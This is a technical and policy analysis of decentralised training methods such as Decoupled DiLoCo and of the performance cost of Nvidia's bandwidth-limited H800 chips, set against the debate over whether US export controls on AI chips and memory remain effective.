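Streaming DiLoCo still requires all groups to stay synchronized, so a failure in one can stop the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement. A central program running on CPUs collects fragments from the groups, applies the outer optimizer and sends back the results. It can proceed with an update from just one group, but waits briefly for others when this will not delay training. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens.

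Google also changed how it averages the groups' weight differences. In practice, these differences point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. If M differences each have length R, their average has a length of about R/√M. The new method averages the lengths and directions separately, then combines them. With 16 groups, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

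The table compares data parallelism (DP) with the new method, using eight groups. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, DP | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, DP | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
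| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Google concludes that the two methods perform equally well, which fits the text scores. The image scores were slightly lower in all three shorter runs but higher in the long one, so more training seems to remove the gap. An MoE with 2.8 billion active parameters also scored about the same with either method.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* announcement (Douillard, 2026) gives the required bandwidth as 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, with chips busy 95% of the time. The lower figure assumes 4-bit updates, and would be 3.3 Gbit/s with BF16. Four bits appears to be close to the minimum, since in a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09% and 2-bit updates raised it by 32%.

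The design's main purpose is to tolerate failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. Douillard contrasts this with 27% for data parallelism, but that baseline has to stop whenever a chip fails. Data parallelism that continues with the remaining chips reached 58%.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2–5 Gbit/s. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the groups in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism over the same connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the comparison with data parallelism "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data centre is better evidence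 that the method hides communication over real long-distance links.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the synchronisation further by letting groups mix their weights approximately, without requiring all of them to agree after each round. It reports better use of the chips, with training progress comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) instead looks for better ways to combine the groups' results, on the premise that infrequent communication makes the averaging worse.

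### What still needs fast links

DiLoCo replaces only the data parallelism between groups of chips. Within each group, the chips must together hold the whole model and exchange data at every step. Moonshot spread one copy of Kimi K2 over 256 H800s, so with the same layout every site would need at least 256 such chips and a fast network. In DeepSeek-V3, each chip sends about 20 GB of expert traffic over InfiniBand in a forward pass of 4,096 tokens. Sending that much over a 1 Gbit/s connection would take about 160 seconds for a single chip.

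Pluralis is trying to remove this restriction by running pipeline parallelism over the internet, so that no participant has to hold the whole model. At DeepSeek-V3's width, the activations for 4,096 tokens take up 59 MB, which would take 8 seconds to upload over a home connection at 60 megabits a second. Pluralis trains its models so that the activations stay within a small subspace, which makes them up to 100 times smaller and could cut the upload to 0.08 seconds. Wider models also help, because the size of the activations grows in proportion to the width while the amount of arithmetic grows with its square.

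Adding groups also makes training less compute-efficient, even when each group has enough chips. Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same trend continued to 10,000 groups, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used at most eight groups, but it suggests that DiLoCo suits a few large sites much better than thousands of small ones.

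## How much does a bandwidth-restricted chip cost its user?

For language models, an H800 differs from an H100 only in its slower NVLink (200 GB/s each way instead of 450). Gregory Allen told the US Congress that Nvidia made the earlier A800 by blowing fuses on A100s to slow their links but not their processing. An H800 user therefore loses the time that an H100 would save on the same job. The evidence below suggests that this is at most about a tenth for a model like DeepSeek-V3, and more for a dense model that relies on tensor parallelism.

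### Comparisons on the same workload

The first estimates date from before Nvidia had shipped the H800 in volume. In a Reuters story carried by the Taipei Times (2023), Naveen Rao, head of the AI company MosaicML, expected a slowdown of 10–30%. To illustrate what a large company could afford, an unnamed industry source gave the hypothetical example of a chip that takes twice as long to train a model, raising the cost of a training run from $10 million to $20 million.

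Rao's range is about right for a dense model with eight-way tensor parallelism and no overlap. The table roughly estimates one layer's forward pass over 4,096 tokens, with arithmetic at 60% of the BF16 peak. It counts only the weight matrices.

| Model | Arithmetic (ms) | NVLink on H100 (ms) | NVLink on H800 (ms) | Extra time on H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 25% |
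| Llama-3.1-405B | 5.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 20% |

In a full run the difference would be smaller, because pipeline bubbles take the same share of time on both chips and some communication can overlap with arithmetic. *FLUX* (2024) describes kernels that do this for tensor-parallel communication. On 128 H800s, with eight-way tensor, eight-way pipeline and two-way data parallelism, they made training up to 1.05 times as fast as with one existing library and up to 1.10 times as fast as with another. On A100s with full-speed NVLink, the corresponding figures were 1.04 and 1.05. Overlap can only recover time that chips spent waiting, so communication had been slowing training by at least these amounts.

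Utilization depends heavily on the amount of tensor parallelism. In *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, apparently A800s, reached an MFU of about 46% with four-way tensor parallelism but only 32% with eight-way. Without matching A100 results, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the slower links. The paper's improved schedule helped much less on H20s, which have faster links and less compute, and this suggests that communication is the main cause of the drop.

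MLPerf, an industry benchmark that would be the natural place to compare the two chips, seems to contain no H800 results. It now includes DeepSeek-V3, and NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports an entry with 8,192 GPUs in GB200 racks.

The best available comparison is between DeepSeek's own run and NVIDIA's tests of the same model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes NVIDIA's tests. All three systems in the table used FP8.

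| | DeepSeek, H800 | NVIDIA, H100 | NVIDIA, GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Tensor parallelism (attention only) | None | 2-way | None |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Expert parallelism | 64-way | 64-way | 64-way |
| Sequences per step | 15,360 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,540 | 1,412 | 4,020 |

DeepSeek's H800s were 9% faster than NVIDIA's H100s, but each side's conditions gave it an advantage. DeepSeek used a larger batch, which helps keep a pipeline full, while NVIDIA forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens, which a real run cannot do. NVIDIA's engineers also used DeepSeek's communication library, DeepEP. An earlier H100 result in NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* was 1,297 tokens a second, so one round of software work raised the H100's speed by as much as the gap between the two chips.

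This comparison shows that a well-tuned H800 cluster can match a good H100 cluster on this model, but not what DeepSeek's engineers could have achieved with H100s.

The GB200 result gives a rough idea of how much a model benefits from much faster links. All 64 chips that share a set of experts sit in one rack, so the whole exchange runs over NVLink. A GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's peak arithmetic and processed 2.8 times as many tokens. That is only about 13% more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic, and some of the gain probably comes from the GB200's larger memory. Once the network was no longer the bottleneck, the main delay came from the CPU, which could not issue work to the GPU fast enough.

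### Where DeepSeek-V3's time went

Zhao and colleagues break down an average training step of 19.9 seconds:

| Activity | Time (s) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes run together | 13.95 | 70% |
| Forward passes alone | 1.13 | 6% |
| Backward passes alone, gradients for inputs | 1.99 | 10% |
| Backward passes alone, gradients for weights | 0.48 | 2% |
| Pipeline bubble | 2.06 | 10% |
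| Optimizer | 0.29 | 1% |

DualPipe hides the expert exchange only while a forward and a backward pass run together. The forward passes and input gradients that run alone take 3.1 seconds, and their communication is probably not hidden. The pipeline bubble would also exist on an H100, because it comes from splitting the model into 16 stages.

The amount of traffic limits how much time faster NVLink could have saved. Each chip handles 30,720 tokens per step. If each token is copied to four nodes and eight experts, and each number takes three bytes for the round trip, a chip sends at most 307 GB over InfiniBand and 613 GB over NVLink during the forward and backward passes. At the practical speeds that Zhao and colleagues give, this takes 7.7 seconds over InfiniBand and 3.8 seconds over NVLink. An H100's NVLink would need 1.7 seconds at the same efficiency, so it would have saved at most 2.1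 seconds per step.

An H100 would have saved at most 2.1 seconds per step, or 11%, and only if none of the NVLink traffic overlapped with anything else. Most of it did overlap, and the InfiniBand transfers took longer than the NVLink transfers. With DeepSeek's layout, the actual slowdown was probably a few percent.

### Why utilisation figures mislead

Zhao and colleagues report two values for V3's MFU because they count attention in two ways. Counting the full matrix of attention scores gives 432 TFLOP/s per chip, an MFU of 43.7%. But a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so nearly half of that matrix is never used, and modern kernels skip it. Counting only the used half gives 385 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 38.9%.

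These figures aren't directly comparable with the 38% that Meta reported for training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, as cited in a blog post, *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*. Meta trained in BF16, whereas DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, which runs twice as fast, and then divided the result by the BF16 peak. This raises DeepSeek's figures, so a direct comparison makes the H800 look at least as good as the H100.

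The table shows how much the choice of peak matters.

| Run | Chip | Main format | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full attention matrix | H800 | FP8 | 432 | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, useful half only | H800 | FP8 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's test | H100 | FP8 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, NVIDIA's test | H100 | FP8 | 784 | 79% | 40% |

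NVIDIA's FP8 run of Llama scores 79% by DeepSeek's method, about twice V3's figure. V3 scores just as low on H100s, so the H800 accounts for little of the gap. V3 scores lower because a sparse model with many small experts is harder to run efficiently than a dense one like Llama.

DeepSeek kept attention and some other operations at higher precision, so the FP8 peak is also an imperfect yardstick. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts V3's utilisation at about 23% of the FP8 peak, but it assumes the PCIe version of the H800, which has a lower peak than the SXM version that Zhao and colleagues describe. Epoch AI's method gives about 17% for the SXM version.

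A fairer comparison is between two dense models, DeepSeek's first large model, which has 67 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3. According to *Re DeepSeek*, a blog post from the company Ceramic, DeepSeek reported using 300,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens to train its model. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 370 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 38% of the BF16 peak, the same as Meta's figure for Llama 3. However, Meta's model and cluster were very large, and efficiency usually falls as clusters grow, so the H800 could still be less efficient at the same scale.

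MFU already accounts for the 20 processors per chip that DeepSeek reserved for communication, because it divides by the peak of all 132. Measured against only the other 112, V3's MFU rises from 39% to 46%. Adding this loss to the H800's penalty would be wrong, because H100s also need processors for communication. Engineers are still trying to reduce the number of processors reserved for this. *HOCCL* (2026), for example, uses 32 H800s to test a way of moving communication off the processors.

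### Peak and achieved arithmetic

The H800 looks much worse under DeepSeek's rule for hiding communication. At peak FP8 speed, an H100 performs 4,400 operations for each byte NVLink can carry, which is within the limit of 6,144 for V4-Pro's experts. An H800 performs 9,900, exceeding the limit by 60%. Over InfiniBand, both chips perform 39,600 operations per byte, more than six times the limit.

But chips run below their peak in practice. If the experts' multiplications run at 60% of peak, the H800's figure for NVLink falls to 5,900, just inside the limit, but InfiniBand is still nearly four times too slow.

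The rule also treats the routed experts in isolation. In V3, one copy of a token sent over InfiniBand serves two experts on average, and attention and the shared expert add arithmetic that can run during the transfer. Over a full training step, V3 does about 25,000 operations for each byte a chip sends over InfiniBand. An effective 40 GB/s is therefore enough for about 1,000 TFLOP/s of arithmetic, more than twice what DeepSeek achieved, so V3 could train efficiently on links that are too slow by the rule when it is applied to a single layer at peak speed.

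### Decoding

Zhao and colleagues calculate that decoding with one expert per chip takes a theoretical minimum of 14.76 milliseconds per token over InfiniBand, against 0.82 on a GB200 rack. This eighteenfold gap comes from the difference between a network of eight-chip servers and a rack in which 72 chips share NVLink. Using H800s instead of H100s does not cause it, because a cluster of H100s with the same network cards also sends 50 GB/s per chip and so has the same minimum.

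It also overstates the GB200's advantage, because its idealised assumptions are less accurate for faster links. They ignore the delay in sending a message, which Zhao and colleagues measured at about 3 microseconds for even the smallest message, over either kind of link. Dispatch and combine each incur this delay. Without it, the two together take 121 microseconds over InfiniBand and 6.7 microseconds on the GB200, so including it hardly changes the InfiniBand time but could nearly double the GB200's.

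Reading weights from memory limits the GB200 more than the exchange does. V3's attention weights for one layer take up about 187 MB in FP8, and one expert takes up 44 MB. A GB200 needs 29 microseconds to read both, over four times as long as the exchange. If every chip has to read a full set of attention weights for each micro-batch, the lower bound on time per token rises from 0.82 to about 3.5 milliseconds, or about 280 tokens a second. Splitting attention across several chips would lower it again. An H800 reads the same weights in 69 microseconds, which is less time than its exchange takes, so InfiniBand remains its bottleneck. On these assumptions, the GB200 is about four times as fast as the H800.

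### Larger training runs

V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the largest runs at the time already used far more. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how data movement increasingly limits larger training runs that must finish in three months.

A larger run needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. If a piece measures I × J × K, the data moved per operation is proportional to

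1/I + 1/J + 1/K

When eight times as many chips share the same matrix multiplication, each chip's piece is half as long on each side, and each operation requires moving twice as much data. A link half as fast therefore becomes the bottleneck with an eighth as many chips. Developers can use more chips before reaching that point by making the model wider or the batch larger, but a batch that is too large wastes data.

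Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that for training runs on H100s with ordinary networks, utilisation begins to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ operations. They assumed that the largest runs grow 4.2-fold a year, which would bring them to that size around 2027. Fast links between all servers would raise the limit to about 10³⁰ operations. At about 10³¹, finishing a run in three months becomes impossible at any bandwidth, because layers and training steps must run in sequence and each exchange of data takes some minimum time.

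These limits come from a simplified model of stacked feed-forward layers, with generally optimistic assumptions such as perfectly even routing. The researchers did not model the H800. Its slower NVLink should make the first limit apply to smaller training runs, but V3's run was about 3,000 times smaller than 10²⁸ FLOP, so its good results are weak evidence about the penalty at that scale.

Later simulations suggest that the penalty appears suddenly as the number of GPUs grows. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) tests many ways of splitting Llama-3.1-405B over 128 to 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch size. Halving the bandwidth between servers doesn't affect training time up to 2,048 GPUs, the size of DeepSeek's cluster. At 4,096, training takes 1.64 times as long, even with the best split for the slower network.

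*Scaling Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar threshold in the size of the group of chips that share fast links. On 8,192 GPUs, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters runs less than 1% slower with groups of 128 than on a network that is equally fast everywhere. With a 29-trillion-parameter model, much of the tensor and expert traffic no longer fits inside a group of that size and has to use the slower links between groups.

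The penalty depends on network speed and the type of parallelism as well as size. According to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), training Grok on 4,096 GPUs is largely insensitive to bandwidth, while training Llama 70B on 128 GPUs is highly sensitive. The Grok system's network links are four times as fast, so it has more bandwidth to spare. *TRANSIT* (2026) compares training with network cards of 400 and 100 gigabits a second. The faster cards give 1.5 times the throughput with sharded data parallelism on 24 GPUs, and 2.4 times on 16 GPUs when tensor parallelism is added. Moving data to CPU memory, so that the same job fits on eight GPUs, lowers these ratios to 1.3 and 1.5.

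Developers with unrestricted chips face the same problem with each new generation. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reports that MFU fell from 59.7% on A100s to 40.8% on H100s, each with its best layout. Arithmetic speed more than tripled between the two chips, while NVLink and memory bandwidth grew by only half. The ratio of arithmetic speed to NVLink bandwidth is about twice as high on an H100 as on an A100, and an H800 has more than twice the H100's ratio.

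In 2023 Rao thought the H800's slower links would not become a barrier for about ten years, because algorithms could work around them. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, expected the gap between the chips sold in China and unrestricted chips to grow quickly as training needs increased. Rao has been right about models of V3's size. The simulations support Dally's view for much larger runs, where halving a link's speed can slow training by far more than 30%.

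### Costs that utilisation leaves out

DeepSeek could have afforded a 10–30% slowdown in training V3. With a slowdown of that size, an H100 cluster would have saved 0.24–0.61 million of the 2.66 million GPU-hours spent on pre-training. That is $0.5–1.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, or 5 to 12 days on 2,048 chips.

Engineering time may have cost more. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* lists custom communication protocols among the ways DeepSeek made up for the H800's slow links, but DeepSeek has not said how many people worked on them or for how long. Software improvements can speed up training a great deal. On identical GB300 hardware, NVIDIA made V3 training about six times as fast in one software framework and nearly ten times as fast in another, where the work took six months. Even its most mature software improved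 by a third between two releases in 2026, from 4,691 tokens a second per GB300 to 6,288 in the later edition of NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*. So a company without strong systems engineers would lose far more to poor software than to the H800's NVLink. But engineers who spend months working around a slow link can't spend that time on other work.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek's methods could produce the reported efficiency on H800s, but says that reproducing them is slow and expensive. The university could not confirm that DeepSeek used only H800s. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If so, DeepSeek could have compared the two chips directly, but it has not published a comparison.

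A restricted chip can also lead to a worse model, which speed measurements would not show. V3's four-node routing limit may have made the model worse by an unknown amount, but a developer with H100s might have needed the limit too.

A buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so the penalty can also be measured in money. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the US think tank IFP, estimates that a supercomputer built from H200s would cost about 50% more for training than a top US system of similar performance. For the B30A, a proposed cut-down Blackwell chip, IFP puts the extra cost at about 20%. Neither figure isolates the effect of slower links, and both apply only if the buyer can get enough chips. DeepSeek could not add more because regulation limited its cluster to about 2,000 GPUs. Doubling that number would have shortened V3's training by up to 27 days,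 compared with at most 12 days from removing a 30% slowdown.

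## Does adaptation weaken controls on interconnect and memory?

Training V3 on H800s cost DeepSeek little extra, so the export control that led to that chip did little to slow the company. The United States has since restricted arithmetic performance and memory as well, and better software and model design compensate for some of these limits more than others.

### What the rules have limited

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips bound for China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The requirement applied only to chips that had both a bandwidth to other chips of at least 600 GB/s and a processing score of at least 4,800. The bandwidth figure added both directions and excluded connections to memory. The score is trillions of operations per second times bits per operation,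 so a chip that runs at 300 TFLOP/s in 16-bit BF16 reaches 4,800.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link threshold. BIS had learned that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. A score of 4,800 is now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. Because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to the same effect, the rule also covers data-centre chips with scores as low as 1,600 if they have a high performance density. This is the score divided by the chip's area.

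In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from chips (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*). The controls apply above 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of memory stack, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A licence exception allows exporters based in the US or certain other countries to make some sales below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre (BIS, *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*). The H100's memory delivers roughly 6 GB/s per square millimetre.

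Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The government later allowed H20 sales again. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, relaxed the policy on exporting some chips to China. The bureau now decides licence applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. Exporters must report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't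 limit it.

The table applies the 2022 and 2023 thresholds to Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | Processing score | In-node link (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Covered in October 2022 | Covered in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
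| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

The H20's score is just below 2,400, the point at which the 2023 rule starts to cover chips of moderate density.

### The argument that efficiency defeats the controls

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who cannot get more chips have to find more efficient methods, which companies with plenty of chips have little reason to look for. It adds that those methods will remain useful when China can make leading chips itself, and that Chinese companies can still buy restricted chips on the black market or use chips located abroad.

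Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) conclude in *Whack-a-Chip* that limits based on chip specifications fail because software keeps making weaker chips more useful. They cite a model from the Chinese company Tencent that has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token (*Hunyuan-Large*, 2024). They say Tencent trained it on H20s, which it could buy legally, and made up for the weaker chips with a mixture of experts, BF16 arithmetic and ZeRO-3 sharding.

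Their evidence that Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s is thin, resting on a statement in the documentation published with the model. They also examined Tencent's code, but it shows only that the scripts are for Nvidia data-centre chips from the A100's generation or later. It doesn't show whether Tencent used H20s or H100s, and Tencent researchers have reported using A100s and H100s for other models. The scripts and documentation also may not describe the original run, because developers often publish training scripts to let others fine-tune a finished model.

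Gupta and colleagues also say that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. RAND, a US research organisation, puts the H20's computational performance 6.7 times lower than the H100's in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Nvidia's peak figures support the larger gap, which matters for pre-training because it depends mainly on arithmetic.

### What an H20 can and cannot do

DeepSeek's H800s averaged 385 TFLOP/s while training V3. The H20's FP8 peak is only 296, so no software could have made it match that rate. If both chips reached the same share of their peak, DeepSeek would have needed 6.7 times as many H20s, or about 13,700. The H20 would probably reach a higher share than the H800 because its links are fast relative to its arithmetic. If the H20s reached 40% of their FP8 peak, as NVIDIA's H100s did with a dense model, DeepSeek would have needed about 6,800.

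At the hourly chip prices StepFun assumed, training V3 on H20s would have cost 1.3 to 2.7 times as much. A company with enough H20s could therefore train such a model, but it would need thousands more chips.

The H20 is much better suited to decoding. At StepFun's prices, reading a byte from its memory costs a third as much as on an H800. RAND therefore warned that China could get around the HBM control by buying H20s, which come with the fast memory that China could not buy separately.

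Decoding also matters for training because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers. A rule that limits only arithmetic therefore leaves much of this work unrestricted.

However, methods designed for one restricted chip may not suit the next. DeepSeek's MLA suits the H800 but does too much arithmetic for an H20. When BIS replaced the link threshold with stricter limits on arithmetic, it made MLA less useful on the chips Chinese companies could still buy. Step-3's attention avoids this problem, so the setback may be temporary.

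### The argument that the controls still work

RAND regards the H800 as the result of a gap in the 2022 rule, which BIS later closed, not as proof that controls fail. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another US think tank, explains how the gap arose. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded only one of the two thresholds, and did not know the company could slow the links on finished chips.

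Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not change the rule until October 2023. In the year to October 2023, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including chips for other uses.

The interconnect control was already weak before Chinese developers adapted to it. In 2023, well before DeepSeek trained V3, Naveen Rao of MosaicML predicted a slowdown of only 10–30% on the H800. Adaptation then recovered part of a modest loss.

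Both think tanks also argue that efficient methods help companies with more chips at least as much. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and NVIDIA used DeepSeek's communication library when it trained a copy of V3 on H100s. A method narrows the gap between two chips only if it helps the restricted one more. Hiding NVLink traffic narrows the gap because the H800 takes longer than the H100 to send the same data. Using fewer active parameters reduces the arithmetic by the same proportion on both chips, so the gap stays the same.

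The number of chips matters far more than the difference in link speed. When CSIS wrote its report, xAI's cluster in Memphis had 200,000 H100s, while regulation had limited DeepSeek to about 2,000 chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

CSIS also cites Liang's estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to the H800. The H800 cannot explain the gap for a model like V3, which trained about as fast on H800s as on H100s. If Liang's estimate is accurate, most of the difference must come from something other than slow links.

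In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a researcher at the US Council on Foreign Relations, applies the argument about chip quantity to China as a whole. He estimates that Huawei's 2025 output would provide at most about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. This assumes that Huawei makes twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates. The 2027 figure is a forecast, but the gap is so large that even a big error would not close it.

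A shortage of memory is part of the reason Huawei's output is low. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but only 200,000–300,000 finished chips, because it lacked HBM. At two dies per chip, as in the Ascend 910C, that many dies would be enough for 750,000 chips. On these figures, the memory shortage cut Huawei's output by 60–73%.

This is the best evidence that a memory control can work, even though compressed attention has reduced how much memory models need. The control affects how many chips Huawei can finish, and shrinking the KV cache does not give Huawei the HBM it needs to build them. But the control came five months after reports of the planned restrictions appeared in July 2024, and RAND says the delay allowed China to stockpile memory.

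A developer could respond to the shortage by designing models for chips with less or slower memory, such as Huawei's 950PR, its chip for prefill. This would reduce the control's effect on prefill, but decoding would still need fast memory.

### Did the controls cause the innovations?

Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by the think tank CSIS, argues that China's efficiency gains are a direct response to US restrictions. CSIS accepts that the H800's limits influenced which methods DeepSeek pursued, but objects that companies everywhere were already trying to use chips more efficiently.

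The origins of the methods mostly support that objection. Microsoft introduced ZeRO in 2019 and NVIDIA published selective recomputation in 2022, both before the controls. Later, Google researchers developed DiLoCo, NVIDIA designed LatentMoE, and OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b fit on one chip. None of these companies had to use chips with slowed links. Even the fastest chips spend time waiting for data, so their owners have similar reasons to reduce that wait.

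DeepSeek's interest in efficient computing also predates the controls. Its parent company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that uses AI for trading, including high-frequency trading, where small delays cost money. According to CSIS, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. DeepSeek therefore began with a large cluster of chips with full-speed links, which weakens the claim that scarcity alone produced its methods.

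Some choices are clearly connected to the controls, especially DeepSeek's decision to train without tensor parallelism. The four-node routing limit is much less connected to them, because it mainly reduced traffic over InfiniBand, where the H800 is no slower than the H100.

The controls might still have made Chinese engineers work harder on efficiency. V3 needed about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. RAND reports that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, which would explain a reduction of only 35% over five months. But Meta had chosen a dense model although mixtures of experts were well known, so it is a poor stand-in for American developers in general. Closed American models would make a better comparison, but their developers do not publish how much compute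 they use.

Scarcity can also slow innovation, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. For example, DeepSeek's larger test of a single design choice, FP8, required training a 230-billion-parameter model twice. If that model used 21 billion parameters per token, like the similarly sized DeepSeek-V2, the two runs took about 7% as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training.

How much the controls slow research depends on which improvements need large experiments. Huawei chose the shape of Pangu Ultra MoE mostly in a simulator, which takes little computing power. Low-precision training needs longer experiments, because methods that look better in short NVFP4 tests often turn out to be worse in long ones. RAND argues more broadly that if scarcity produced better research, startups with few chips would lead the field.

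### Longer texts use up the savings

Attention research has reduced the need for memory far more than any other adaptation to limited hardware. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 KB of cache per token, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 0.89 KB, a 79-fold reduction. If people used the models in the same way, a chip could hold the caches of many more users, and restricting its memory would matter much less.

But people now give models much longer texts. In V3's live service, the model drew on an average of 4,989 tokens of text to generate each new token, which took up about 350 MB of cache. In the traffic that DeepSeek published for V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, prompts averaged 98,440 tokens, which take up about 88 MB. Because texts were 20 times as long, the memory needed per user fell only fourfold. The samples come from different services and may not represent all users, but they show how quickly longer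 texts can offset a memory saving. A fourfold increase in simultaneous users would offset the rest.

CSIS describes the same effect, known as Jevons' paradox, for computing power. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to increase that year's spending on chips and data centres by nearly half. The price of renting H100s from Amazon also rose as customers started using DeepSeek's models.

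The savings still let a company with few chips offer services it otherwise could not. But a competitor with more memory can use the same compressed attention to serve more people or process longer texts, so the company remains at a disadvantage.

### Smuggled, rented and undisclosed chips

Published models are an unreliable measure of how well the controls work because outsiders rarely know which chips a company used. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. CSIS notes that admitting to using H100s would mean confessing to breaking US law, so DeepSeek would have a reason to hide it. SemiAnalysis, relying partly on anonymous sources, estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s besides the H800s and H100s mentioned earlier.

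CSIS considers V3's design strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s, since many of its methods suit chips with limited link bandwidth. This is only partly convincing, because the main bottleneck for V3's expert traffic was InfiniBand, not NVLink. The lack of tensor parallelism is better evidence of H800 use, though NVIDIA later trained V3 on GB200s without it too. Even if DeepSeek trained V3 only on H800s, it could have used other chips for the experiments leading up to it.

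According to CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale chip smuggling while Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s. By early 2024, after BIS had restricted those chips, smugglers were moving H100s in large numbers. The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Stricter rules can therefore make official figures less informative, because more of the trade becomes illegal and hidden.

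Chinese companies have also used restricted technology without importing the finished chips. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so Huawei's recent output does not show what factories in China can produce. US rules also let Chinese companies rent American chips through the cloud. The developers of a successful Chinese model may therefore have adapted to weak chips or had access to better ones.

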